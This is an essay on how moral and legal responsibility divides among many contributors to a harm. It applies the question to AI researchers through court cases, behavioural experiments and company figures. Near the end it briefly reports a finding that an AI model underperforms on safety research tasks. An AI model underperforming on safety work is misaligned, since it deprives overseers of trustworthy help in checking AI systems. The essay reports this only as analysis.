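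Suppose that without the safety researcher's work, the system would have a 12% chance of killing everyone, and that her work reduces the chance to 10%. She prevents 160 million expected deaths. If she does this so that the company can release the system, Kutz's principle makes her accountable too, although she may have been right to do the work. A government inspector who ran the same tests to decide whether to ban the system would not be a participant, because she wouldn't be trying to help the company finish it.

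The cleaner works for her wages and would just as happily clean a school. She may still be a cause, but so are many people whom nobody blames. In Kahn's example, a terrorist blows up a university class. An administrator had assigned the room and a lecturer had sent the students into it, but we easily single out the terrorist as responsible. Lawson's principle might hold the cleaner responsible, since she knows what the company is building and that her work supports it. That seems harsh, which is a reason to require more than knowledge for responsibility.

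Levine counts shareholders as participants because they choose to join a formal body. In his view, someone who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem even if he had no reason to know about the negligence. But an investor who buys shares from another investor gives the company no money, so he may participate without helping to cause the deaths. A saver whose pension fund bought the shares without her knowledge seems to do neither.

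A user who pays for the company's chatbot may be a cause without being a participant in Kutz's sense. She wants help with her emails and doesn't intend to build the new system, just as a driver doesn't intend to warm the planet. She is a participant in Wieland and van Oeveren's sense, because her money adds to the project's funds. On Nefsky's account, she could help to stop the project by cancelling her subscription, as long as losing enough users could stop it and nobody yet knows how many will cancel.

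If only the company or the government is responsible, none of these five people is responsible merely for having contributed. That is plausible for the cleaner and the user, but much less plausible for a researcher who understood the danger, could easily have worked elsewhere and helped to build the system anyway.

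## How have courts divided one harm among thousands of contributors?

Unlike philosophers, judges have to settle disputes about shared responsibility, because they must decide how much a defendant pays. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered what one man owed the victim of a crime that thousands of others had also committed. Five justices concluded that he owed part of her loss, three that he owed nothing, and one that he owed all of it.

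### One offender among thousands

The victim, whom the courts called Amy, was eight and nine years old when her uncle abused her and made images of the abuse. A criminal court gave him a long prison sentence and ordered him to pay her about $6,000 in restitution. By 1999 her therapist thought she had recovered. At 17 she learned that people were trading the images on the internet, and her trauma returned. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited a count of at least 35,000 images of her in evidence from more than 3,200 criminal cases.

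Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing between 150 and 300 images of child abuse, two of which showed Amy. She asked that he pay for her entire loss from the trade in her images, which she put at nearly $3.4 million. Most of this was lost income, and about $500,000 was for treatment. Both sides agreed that she didn't know who Paroline was and that none of her losses came from knowing about him in particular.

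Federal law required courts to order restitution for the full amount of a victim's losses, but only for losses that resulted from the defendant's own crime. The trial judge awarded Amy nothing, because prosecutors couldn't show that she would have lost any less without Paroline's crime. The Fifth Circuit then ruled that he owed her the full amount of her losses.

### A useful fiction

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that Paroline's conduct did not meet the usual test for causation. Thousands of people would have viewed the images without him, and nobody could prove that Amy would have suffered less. He also differed from Parfit's two gunmen because his two images could not have caused her whole loss by themselves.

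Amy and the government asked the Court to use a looser test from tort law, which covers wrongs for which people can sue one another. Under *aggregate causation*, each member of a group counts as a cause if the group together caused the harm and none of them would count as a cause under the usual test. The Restatement, a standard summary of American law, gives the example of three people who happen to lean on a car at the same moment and roll it off a cliff. Any two of them could have moved the car, but none could have done it alone. All three count as causes, as they would under the NESS test.

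Kennedy called aggregate causation a legal fiction because he thought an act can't strictly be a cause of an outcome if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A supporter of the NESS test would say it isn't a fiction. Kennedy thought courts needed the idea even though it was one, because without it someone could recover her losses if one wrongdoer hurt her but not if thousands did.

Kennedy refused to make Paroline liable for all of Amy's losses, as she wanted. That would have made him pay for the acts of thousands of strangers, with no practical way of getting any money back from them. Kennedy thought this might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The majority instead told trial judges to order an amount that reflects the defendant's relative role in causing the loss. They could consider how many offenders there were, how many of them courts were likely to convict,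 how many images the defendant had, and whether he had made or distributed any. The amount should be neither severe nor token. The majority gave no formula and sent the case back without naming a sum.

### Nothing or everything

Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that Amy deserved restitution, but argued that Congress's law made it impossible to award, because prosecutors had to prove how much of her loss came from Paroline's crime and nobody could know that. He expected the majority's approach to produce arbitrary numbers. When judges had awarded Amy less than her full losses, they had ordered other offenders to pay anything from $50 to $530,000, and most owed $5,000 or less. Her lawyers had estimated that an equal share among 71,000 offenders would be $47. Kennedy had ruled out trivial awards, but Roberts didn't see how a judge who assessed Paroline's contribution fairly could avoid one.

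Roberts answered "nothing" because of how he read one law, and he urged Congress to fix that law. His answer doesn't support the inefficacy argument, because he never suggested that Paroline hadn't wronged Amy.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have ordered Paroline to pay the full amount under *joint and several liability*, a rule that lets a victim collect her whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. Courts traditionally use it when there is no practical way to divide an injury among wrongdoers, or when they act together. Sotomayor thought both were true here, because nobody could say that Paroline had caused five extra minutes of therapy, and because people who trade such images know they are contributing to a common market. Kennedy answered that Paroline had never had contact with most of the others.

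Sotomayor also pointed out that somebody has to bear the risk that most offenders will never pay. The victim bears it if each offender owes only a share, while the first offenders caught bear it if each owes the full amount. She thought Congress had chosen to protect the victim. A judge could let offenders pay in instalments to avoid ruining them. A rich offender might pay about $56,000 a year, which would match Amy's expected losses over 60 years, and payments from other offenders would reduce what he eventually owed.

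To see how much depends on this choice, suppose the thousand-researcher project causes a smaller accident instead of a catastrophe. The accident costs its victims $10 million, and they can find only 400 of the 1,000 researchers. A court has already decided that the researchers acted wrongfully.

| Rule | Most that one researcher can owe | Most that the victims can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for what would not have happened without you | Nothing | Nothing |
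| Equal shares | $10,000 | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $10 million, if the 400 can afford it |

Under the last rule, a researcher who paid more than her share could often sue the others for contribution, meaning their shares of the damages. Kennedy rejected full liability partly because he found little legal authority for giving Paroline that right.

### What Congress changed in 2018

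Congress largely adopted the majority's approach. The amended law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires a judge to determine the victim's full loss from the trade in her images, then order the defendant to pay an amount that reflects his relative role, with a minimum of $3,000.

The $3,000 minimum is more than sixty times the $47 that Amy's lawyers had calculated. If all 71,000 offenders paid it, the total would be $213 million for a loss of $3.4 million. The law therefore ends every defendant's liability once the victim has recovered her full loss, which in Amy's case would take 1,134 minimum payments. A victim can also choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a reserve funded partly by charges on convicted offenders.

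Congress said it aimed to compensate victims for harm from every offender who contributes to it, and called this an aggregate causation standard. The $3,000 figure keeps awards from becoming trivial, which is a sensible goal for a compensation scheme, but nobody set it by measuring how much harm one offender causes.

### When nobody knows who did it

Amy could at least prove that Paroline had possessed her images, but Judith Sindell couldn't prove that any of the companies she sued had made the drug that injured her. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed during pregnancy to prevent miscarriages. Between 1.5 and 3 million women took it, and some of their daughters developed cancer ten or more years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell whose product Sindell's mother had used.

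California's highest court had already ruled on a smaller version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot hadn't caused it. One of the two hunters had certainly caused the injury, whereas only five companies were involved in Sindell's appeal, and perhaps none of them had made the DES her mother took.

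In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created *market-share liability* by four votes to three. The injured person has to sue companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, in this case DES. Each company then pays a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it shows that it could not have made the product that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

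Justice Frank Richardson objected that a company might have to pay a woman even though it most likely had nothing to do with her illness. He was right about individual cases, but over many cases a company's total payments should roughly match the harm it caused. Suppose a company made 10% of the drug, and 1,000 women each suffered a loss of $100,000. The company probably injured about 100 of them, and if they could prove it, it would owe them $10 million. Under market-share liability, it pays $10,000 to each of the 1,000 women, also a total of $10 million.

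This defence of shares doesn't apply to the thousand researchers. The DES companies injured different women, and shares were a way of estimating the damage each company had done separately. The researchers would all have helped to cause the same damage, so there is no separate amount to estimate, and a court would need another reason to split the bill equally.

Sindell had also argued that the companies acted together, which could have made each of them liable for all the harm. The court disagreed. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but businesses commonly do that, and it didn't amount to a common plan to leave the drug untested. By the same reasoning, ten AI companies would not become liable for one another's accidents just by using similar methods. Researchers on a single project do share a plan, but under the court's rule, it would have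 to be a plan to do something wrongful to make them liable for one another's actions.

### 0.38% of the cost of a flood

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a home in Huaraz that a glacial lake could flood. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that its greenhouse gases had helped melt the glaciers above the lake. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that he wanted RWE to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000, because he estimated that RWE had produced that share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

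Even this share depends on which emissions one counts. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a briefing from the German parliament's research service, puts RWE's share at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. By the second measure, RWE would owe about €11,000 of the same bill.

A court in Essen rejected the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, it reasoned that the danger of a flood would remain without RWE's emissions. In May 2025 the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a higher regional court, dismissed Lliuya's appeal but disagreed about causation. On the facts as he presented them, it regarded RWE's emissions as a necessary condition of the harm, even though many others had contributed. The two courts may have had different harms in mind, since without RWE's emissions there might still be a danger of flooding, but not exactly the same one.

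RWE also argued that its 0.38% share was too small to matter. The judges in Hamm answered that they had to compare a contribution with the other contributions rather than with the total, and RWE is one of the world's largest emitters. Columbia Law School compares this to judging a drop in the ocean by the size of the other drops. The test counts against RWE because most emitters are far smaller. It would help little with 1,000 researchers who all contribute equally.

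The court added that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s and that its government permits would not protect it from a claim. AFP's *German court sets climate precedent but rejects Peruvian farmer's claim* (2025) quotes the court as saying that a polluter might have to bear costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions".

Lliuya lost because the danger to his own home was too small. The court's experts estimated a 1% chance that a flood would threaten it within 30 years. He wanted the judges to multiply that figure by two to four to allow for further warming, but they said the result would still be below 5%, which was too low. The judges' views on liability therefore didn't affect the outcome, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that other courts don't have to follow those views. RWE said in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian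 plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that the attempt to create a precedent had failed.

Dividing a harm into small shares can also make a lawsuit hardly worth bringing. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the cost of the court and its experts at about €800,000, or 47 times what Lliuya sought. Still, four residents of an Indonesian island had a similar case pending in Switzerland against the cement company Holcim when Columbia Law School published its analysis. They put Holcim's share of emissions at 0.42%.

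### Paying without blame

These cases are weak evidence about who deserves blame. The judges in Hamm were willing in principle to make a company pay for lawful emissions, and a Minnesota court made a shipping company pay for damage to a dock even though its crew had acted prudently. The California judges noted that drug companies could insure themselves and pass the cost on to the public, but guilt cannot be transferred this way. Under joint and several liability, the person who pays the most may do so only because they have the most money.

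A small restitution order doesn't imply little blame. Nobody suggested dividing Paroline's guilt by 71,000, and he owed restitution in addition to his criminal punishment.

Liability rules could still affect what companies do beforehand. The court in *Sindell* expected drug companies to take more care if they had to pay for the injuries they caused. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the incentive stops growing once the possible damage exceeds that amount. A company that caused human extinction would pay no damages, because no one would be left to sue it.

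Lliuya sued before any flood had happened, and he wanted money for protection rather than compensation. His claim made sense because engineers know how to protect a town from a lake, so each emitter could pay for part of the work. Collecting a thousandth of the cost from each researcher would help only if there were some way to protect people from the finished system. If there weren't, a court would have to stop the project, which is a much bigger step than ordering a company to pay €17,000.

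## Do people act worse when no one of them is decisive?

People may act on the inefficacy argument whether or not it is sound. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering students in Bonn money if they agreed to let mice be killed. Some students decided alone and others in groups of eight, where one student's refusal might not save any mice.

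### Eight people and eight mice

The 252 participants, most of them undergraduates, read how a laboratory gasses mice and watched a video of four mice dying. Each of the 124 people who decided alone could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or turn down the money and have the mouse live for about two more years in a comfortable cage.

The other 128 people formed 16 groups of eight. Each person also chose between €10 and nothing, but if even one member of a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die. The members chose at the same time and couldn't talk to one another.

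Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in the 16 groups, where all the mice died. If groups had no effect, a gap between the percentages at least this large would still occur by chance in about one experiment in 25, so the result is only moderately strong.

That last fact makes the change in behaviour look bigger than it was. Even if people in groups had taken the money only as often as people alone, all eight members would have refused in only about 0.7% of groups (0.54⁸). One taker was enough, so nearly every group would still have lost its mice. The rise of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of the change.

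Yet that figure may understate the effect, because a group member's choice could kill eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they decided alone. Nobody in the experiment faced that choice, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how much people differ in their feelings about the mice.

The mice were surplus animals of the kind laboratories routinely gas, so all of them would have died without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards, so they couldn't use it as an excuse while they were choosing.

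### What participants believed about the others

A group member's refusal changed the outcome only if the other seven members refused too. Right after choosing, each member estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. About half put it above 10%, but based on people's actual choices, it was around 0.2%. Members who gave higher estimates were much less likely to take the money.

A person deciding alone saved one mouse for certain by refusing. A group member who thought she had a 12.5% chance of being pivotal, and so of saving eight mice, could also expect to save one. At 10%, she could expect to save 0.8 of a mouse, and at the real odds less than 0.02. Many group members therefore had nearly as much reason to refuse as people who decided alone, but only because they overestimated their influence.

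People might have given low estimates of their chance of being decisive to excuse what they had just done. In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved observers to estimate the same chance. The observers' average was close to the participants', which makes a widespread self-serving bias less likely. But people who refuse may assume that others would refuse too. Their choices and estimates would then be correlated even if the estimates had no influence on the choices.

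### A second test, with a charity

The second experiment had 481 participants and used charity donations instead of mice. Participants deciding alone could take €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity would get €120, but only if nobody took the money. Alone, 39.7% took it, and in groups 58.3% did. None of the 15 groups made a donation. The result is a useful confirmation of the first experiment, although the same team ran both in the same city.

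Participants then unexpectedly had to choose again. Group members first learned whether anyone had cancelled their donation, and the share of them who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Among people who decided alone, the share rose by less than one point. Group members whose estimate of their own influence had fallen were more likely to take the money the second time.

Experimenters can mistake the effect of repetition for the effect of something else. A 2013 mouse study by Falk and Szech seemed to show that markets erode morals, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced its main effect and traced it to repeated play instead of markets. Repetition alone can't easily explain the rise in the charity experiment, because people who decided alone also chose twice and hardly changed. Resentment might explain some of the rise, since group members had just learned that somebody else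 had taken the money.

In another version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody in a group had taken the money, a refusal could no longer save the donation, and 145 of the 153 people who chose after that point took the money too. Of the 87 people who could still save the donation, 28 (32%) took the money. That is a smaller share than among people who decided alone, but the donation at stake was also eight times as large.

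Most of them were willing to give up €10 for the charity while that could still help, and few were willing once it couldn't, so being in a group didn't simply make people selfish. Since Falk and colleagues assigned the order at random, many of the 145 would probably have refused the €10 if the donation had still been intact. They would then have met Pinkert's requirement that people be ready to do their part if others do. But only two of the 30 groups made a donation, because one person could cancel it.

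In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice wouldn't affect the outcome still turned the money down. Falk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such people follow a moral rule whatever the results, but acknowledge that some may have made a mistake.

### When a norm condemns the deal

In the version where people took turns, the harm had already happened by the time most of them chose. The replacement excuse applies earlier, when the harm hasn't happened yet but someone else is ready to do it. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people use this excuse to justify selfish choices, in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*.

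In an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. In the published version, they say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's influence.

Even the cautious version matters for the thousand-researcher project. If it is right, two companies with equally replaceable staff could behave differently because one has a settled view that certain work is wrong. But a norm has to be clear to have this effect, and AI researchers disagree about which systems are too dangerous to build.

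### How observers assign blame

People who use the excuse may also hope that others will accept it. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested how observers divide blame when a team fails. In one experiment, 61 psychology students in London judged imaginary teams whose players had to click on a moving dot. A team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. The students rated, from 0 to 10, how much each player was to blame for a loss.

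A failed in every case in the table, which compares A's average rating with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. This degree falls as a person gets further from being pivotal.

| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | A's average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 6.95 |

A's blame fell when B succeeded, because B's success made A's success unnecessary, and it hardly changed when C succeeded. If the students had followed the share-of-the-total view and divided a fixed amount of blame among the players who failed, A's share would have grown from a quarter to a third in either case. An earlier experiment with 83 students in Jerusalem had the same pattern of blame.

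The ratings only roughly follow how close a player was to being pivotal. A's degree of responsibility is four times as high in the last row as in the second, but the students blamed A less than twice as much. When all four players failed, the students blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four were equally far from being pivotal.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explained this by adding a second factor they call criticality, meaning how important a person seems before anybody acts. They asked 40 people online to rate how critical a player was in various teams and how responsible the player was for the result. When two players were equally far from being pivotal, participants held the more critical one more responsible. In one comparison, they gave the more critical player 66 points for responsibility and the other 25.

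Sometimes criticality, meaning how indispensable a player's success was from the start, mattered more than whether the player was pivotal. Suppose all four players on a team fail. Each was pivotal if one success would have been enough to win, but none was if all four had to succeed, since the other three failures would have lost the game anyway. Yet participants held a player more responsible when all four had to succeed. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) later found, in *Making a positive difference*, that judgements of criticality are closely linked to thoughts about responsibility.

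Observers also care how badly somebody performed, even when it doesn't affect the result. Lagnado and colleagues describe a game in which players estimated the number of triangles in a picture. In one version, the team lost if anybody was off by more than two. A player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three, although either error was enough to lose.

The public might therefore put less blame on a researcher who says that the project had 300 people to spare, though perhaps not excuse them entirely. It is hard to predict how much less, because these experiments used small teams and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a thousand people. The players were also trying to succeed, whereas a researcher chooses to take part, and people may forgive a slow reaction more readily than a choice.

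### The excuses of AI developers

Students choosing between €10 and a mouse's life are in a very different situation from engineers with careers and colleagues. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper in *AI and Society*, draws on existing studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency, meaning their capacity to make moral choices and answer for them. The paper compares the developers' answers with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum associated with the problem of many hands.

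According to the paper, developers are central to the AI business, but companies give them little standing as moral agents. The same studies provide evidence that developers consider themselves responsible for more than their role requires, so the paper does not conclude that they merely use their jobs as an excuse. They lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices, and many of their workplaces make it hard to act on their convictions.

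This is weaker evidence about what makes people act badly than an experiment would be. People who tell an interviewer that they feel responsible may still take the money, and the paper mainly aims to make a moral argument, not to measure behavior. But its diagnosis fits Bartling and Özdemir's suggestion about norms. An engineer who has nobody to discuss her doubts with can't easily tell whether her profession condemns what she is doing, and neither can the person who would replace her.

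### What should a group teach its members?

None of these experiments can show that the excuse is sound. Most of the students in the groups took the money, but they could be wrong, and so could observers who blame them less for it. A person can also accept the facts behind the excuse and still reject it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide huge losses at the American energy company Enron. He said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this no more excused him than it would excuse a murderer.

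The results matter more for deciding what a group should teach. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have given up about €71 to prevent the deaths of eight mice, while each person who took the money gained only €10. So most groups would have been much better off, by their own standards, if everyone had refused without calculating. The €71 estimate depends on the same assumptions as the 8.9% figure, but the groups faced the same problem as Alice and Bob did with their buttons.

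Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations give people individual responsibility instead of spreading it across a group. An organisation can do this honestly by changing who decides, for example by letting any one member stop a project. Telling members that they have more influence than they do would be dishonest, even though the students who overestimated their influence behaved better.

What teaching can achieve also depends on how many refusals it takes to prevent the harm. In the mouse groups, the mice survived only if all eight members refused, so if each member had refused with a probability of 90%, the mice would still have died in 57% of the groups. The thousand-researcher project would stop if 301 people refused, so a norm against the work could succeed there even if more than two-thirds of the staff ignored it.

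## What does one AI researcher contribute?

The thousand-researcher project can lose 300 people and still go ahead. Outsiders don't know how many people any real company could lose in the same way, but they do know how fast Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has grown. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The figures come from the registration statement Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

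In those 21 months Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people, or one every three and a half hours. At that rate, a resignation would reduce the company's headcount for only a few hours on average, although it might take months to find someone with the same skills. Since 940 people were enough to build the Claude models of 2024, the company may be able to lose many of its 5,300 employees and still build new models, unless those take far more work.

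These totals include recruiters and salespeople, and even the technical staff have very different roles. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an online copy of the signatures, lists Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", like many of his colleagues. In his comment, Joseph says that he leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude.

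Scientists also differ widely in how much they publish. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* publications was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with only one. Among 1,000 authors who fitted this pattern, about 600 would have a single publication and six would have exactly ten. The pattern may not hold at AI companies, and Lotka's count ignores how important each publication was. Still, his finding is a reason to doubt that real researchers are as interchangeable as the thousand in the example.

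### Four jobs

How much one person contributes depends on her job, and so does the choice of measure.

| Job | What one would need to know | High answer | Low answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who can stop a training run | Whether her order would hold, and what rivals would do | Marginal difference | Equal share |
| Author of a method that others adopt | How soon someone else would have found it | Shapley value, if the project needs the method | Marginal difference of resigning now |
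| One engineer among hundreds | The buffer in her team, and how fast the company could replace her | Kutz's complicity principle | Marginal difference |
| Safety researcher | Whether the company would release the system without her work | Kutz's complicity principle | Marginal difference, which may be a reduction in harm |

Suppose the thousand-researcher project also has a leader who can stop it by herself. If her order would hold, her marginal difference is the full 800 million expected deaths, even with all 1,000 researchers at work. Under an equal split, her share would be about 800,000, the same as each researcher's. Her Shapley value is about 240 million, or 30% of the total, like the investor's in the earlier example.

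If a chief executive stopped the work, her board might dismiss her and restart it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that a majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders will direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors, so four founders are enough to decide those votes. If all seven voted the same way, three others would have to switch before the result depended on any one founder. Each founder's degree of responsibility would therefore be 1/4, compared with 1/301 for a researcher in the project. The founders don't vote on individual training runs, but they help elect some of the directors who could overrule a chief executive who stopped one.

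A researcher may never work for the companies that use her method. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. If one of the paper's eight authors, most of whom worked at Google, had resigned a few years later, every company could still have used the transformer. How much difference an author makes therefore depends mostly on what would have happened if she hadn't published.

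Suppose a researcher publishes a new method that makes the thousand-researcher project finish six months earlier. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 400 million years of life, equivalent to the deaths of 10 million people with 40 years left to live. If another team would have published the same method a month later, she sped up the project by only one month, and the expected loss she caused is equivalent to about 1.7 million such deaths. How much she is to blame is a separate question, because she may have had no way to foresee what others would build with the method.

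One person can hold several of these jobs in turn. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example of how Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI progress. Amodei is now Anthropic's chief executive.

An engineer's contribution can depend more on the size of her team than on the size of the company. If a team of five needs four people to keep a vital piece of software running, two resignations could halt the work of thousands. In *AI #190*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a small team at Anthropic took five months to build Scion, the company's internal replacement for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. An engineer on such a team could be much closer to pivotal than you would guess from the company's headcount, at least until other people learn how the software works.

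The safety researcher is the hardest to assess, because even the direction of her effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the example, her work cut the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 10%. If the company would have released the more dangerous system anyway, she prevents 160 million expected deaths. If it would have withheld the system without her work, she adds 800 million. Her expected effect is zero if the chance that it would have released the system anyway is about 83% (10 divided by 12), and if she likes her job, she has a motive to guess that the chance is higher.

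Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much about safety work that speeds up AI development, although he sees arguments on both sides. The calculation favours the safety researcher at a reckless company that would have gone ahead without her work, and counts against her at a company that would otherwise have waited. Her influence also lasts only as long as her employer keeps her. Mowshowitz reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, and complained that the company hadn't explained why.

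### When AI systems do the work

All of these estimates change if AI systems take over part of the researchers' work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced all these figures itself and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading.

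The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. If Anthropic now produces five times as much code as before and people write a fifth of it, they write as much as when they wrote all of it. Mowshowitz reports that the amount of code at Anthropic is still growing exponentially.

Employees' descriptions of their own work are more informative. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the July statement that a year earlier he had written his own code and used Claude for suggestions. Now he gives Claude general instructions, and it runs experiments faster than he ever could. Joseph wrote that the models take on more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Both men have a stake in Claude's reputation, but they gave these facts as reasons to worry.

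Automation would lower the number of people needed to finish the thousand-researcher project. Suppose AI systems did half the work, so that any 350 people could finish it. If the company kept all 1,000 researchers, it would take 651 resignations to stop the project, up from 301, and each researcher's degree of responsibility would fall from 1/301 to 1/651. But if the company cut its staff to exactly 350, every one of them would be pivotal. Whether automation makes researchers more replaceable therefore depends on how many the company keeps and what they do. Anthropic was still hiring quickly in 2026.

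It could also concentrate responsibility in a few people. If ten people directed the AI systems and the project needed at least eight of them, any three could stop it by leaving. The other 990 people would be useful but no longer necessary, so the project would continue even if they all left. Each director's Shapley value would be a tenth of the total, or 80 million expected deaths, which is a hundred times each researcher's earlier value. The other 990 would each have a value of zero, even if they kept helping.

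If AI systems took over the researchers' work, the staff would lose one of their few ways of stopping a dangerous project. A mass refusal works only while the company needs the people who refuse, so a researcher who hopes to join one has a reason not to wait too long. Anthropic seems to want automation to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's registration statement as a plan to have its AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

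In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted a finding that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If other models have the same weakness, automation could replace the engineers who make systems more capable before it replaces safety researchers. A safety researcher's work would then become more valuable relative to an engineer's, though she would also have more systems to check.

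### A company's effect and an employee's effect

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He believes that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause this or play an important part in it. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

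He took the job partly because he thinks whether a company makes the world better is a separate question from whether one more employee does. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. But he doesn't think his decision depends on this, because a person can do good work inside a harmful company.

In a footnote, Carlsmith gives the main reason for caution, which is that a new employee, to a first approximation, strengthens whatever the company is already doing. Suppose a company of 5,300 people raises the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and all its employees contribute equally. One more employee then adds about 15,000 expected deaths. To do more good than harm, her safety work would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 530,000. Someone working on a serious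 flaw might achieve that, but it is far from guaranteed.

A manager might also make the world more dangerous by cutting short a test that would have found a fault, even if the company as a whole makes the world safer by being more careful than its rivals.

Carlsmith judges Anthropic's net effect partly by imagining the AI industry without it, and he finds that industry more worrying. He adds that the comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers had spread out among governments, charities and other companies, the world without Anthropic might look better than it first seems. A single employee's contribution can likewise be compared with what they would otherwise do. A reader objected that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty to restrain AI companies. Carlsmith wrote that if he left, it would most likely be because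 he could do better work elsewhere.

The footnote also distinguishes between how much good a job does and whether it is permissible to take it. Some moral rules might forbid joining a harmful company even if the employee would improve it. Under some theories of choice, a person should also consider what her decision implies about others who reason like her. If 300 of a researcher's colleagues think so much like her that they would all leave if she did, then under these theories her choice decides whether the project survives. In the ordinary calculation, her choice makes no difference to the project's survival unless it influences theirs.

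Carlsmith doesn't try to settle these questions in the post. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including companies he thinks are more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. That is weak support for a general claim that working at such companies is permissible, since people tend to judge their friends kindly. But it does work as an objection to the simple argument that nobody should ever work for a harmful company. It also applies much better to people who work on safety than to an engineer whose only effect is to make the next model arrive sooner.

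### The employees' statement

Carlsmith also signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress at the frontier if necessary. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they didn't call for a pause.

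The copy of the signatures from the day of publication lists 1,134 people, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as well as a recruiter and an account executive. The developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* says that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording.

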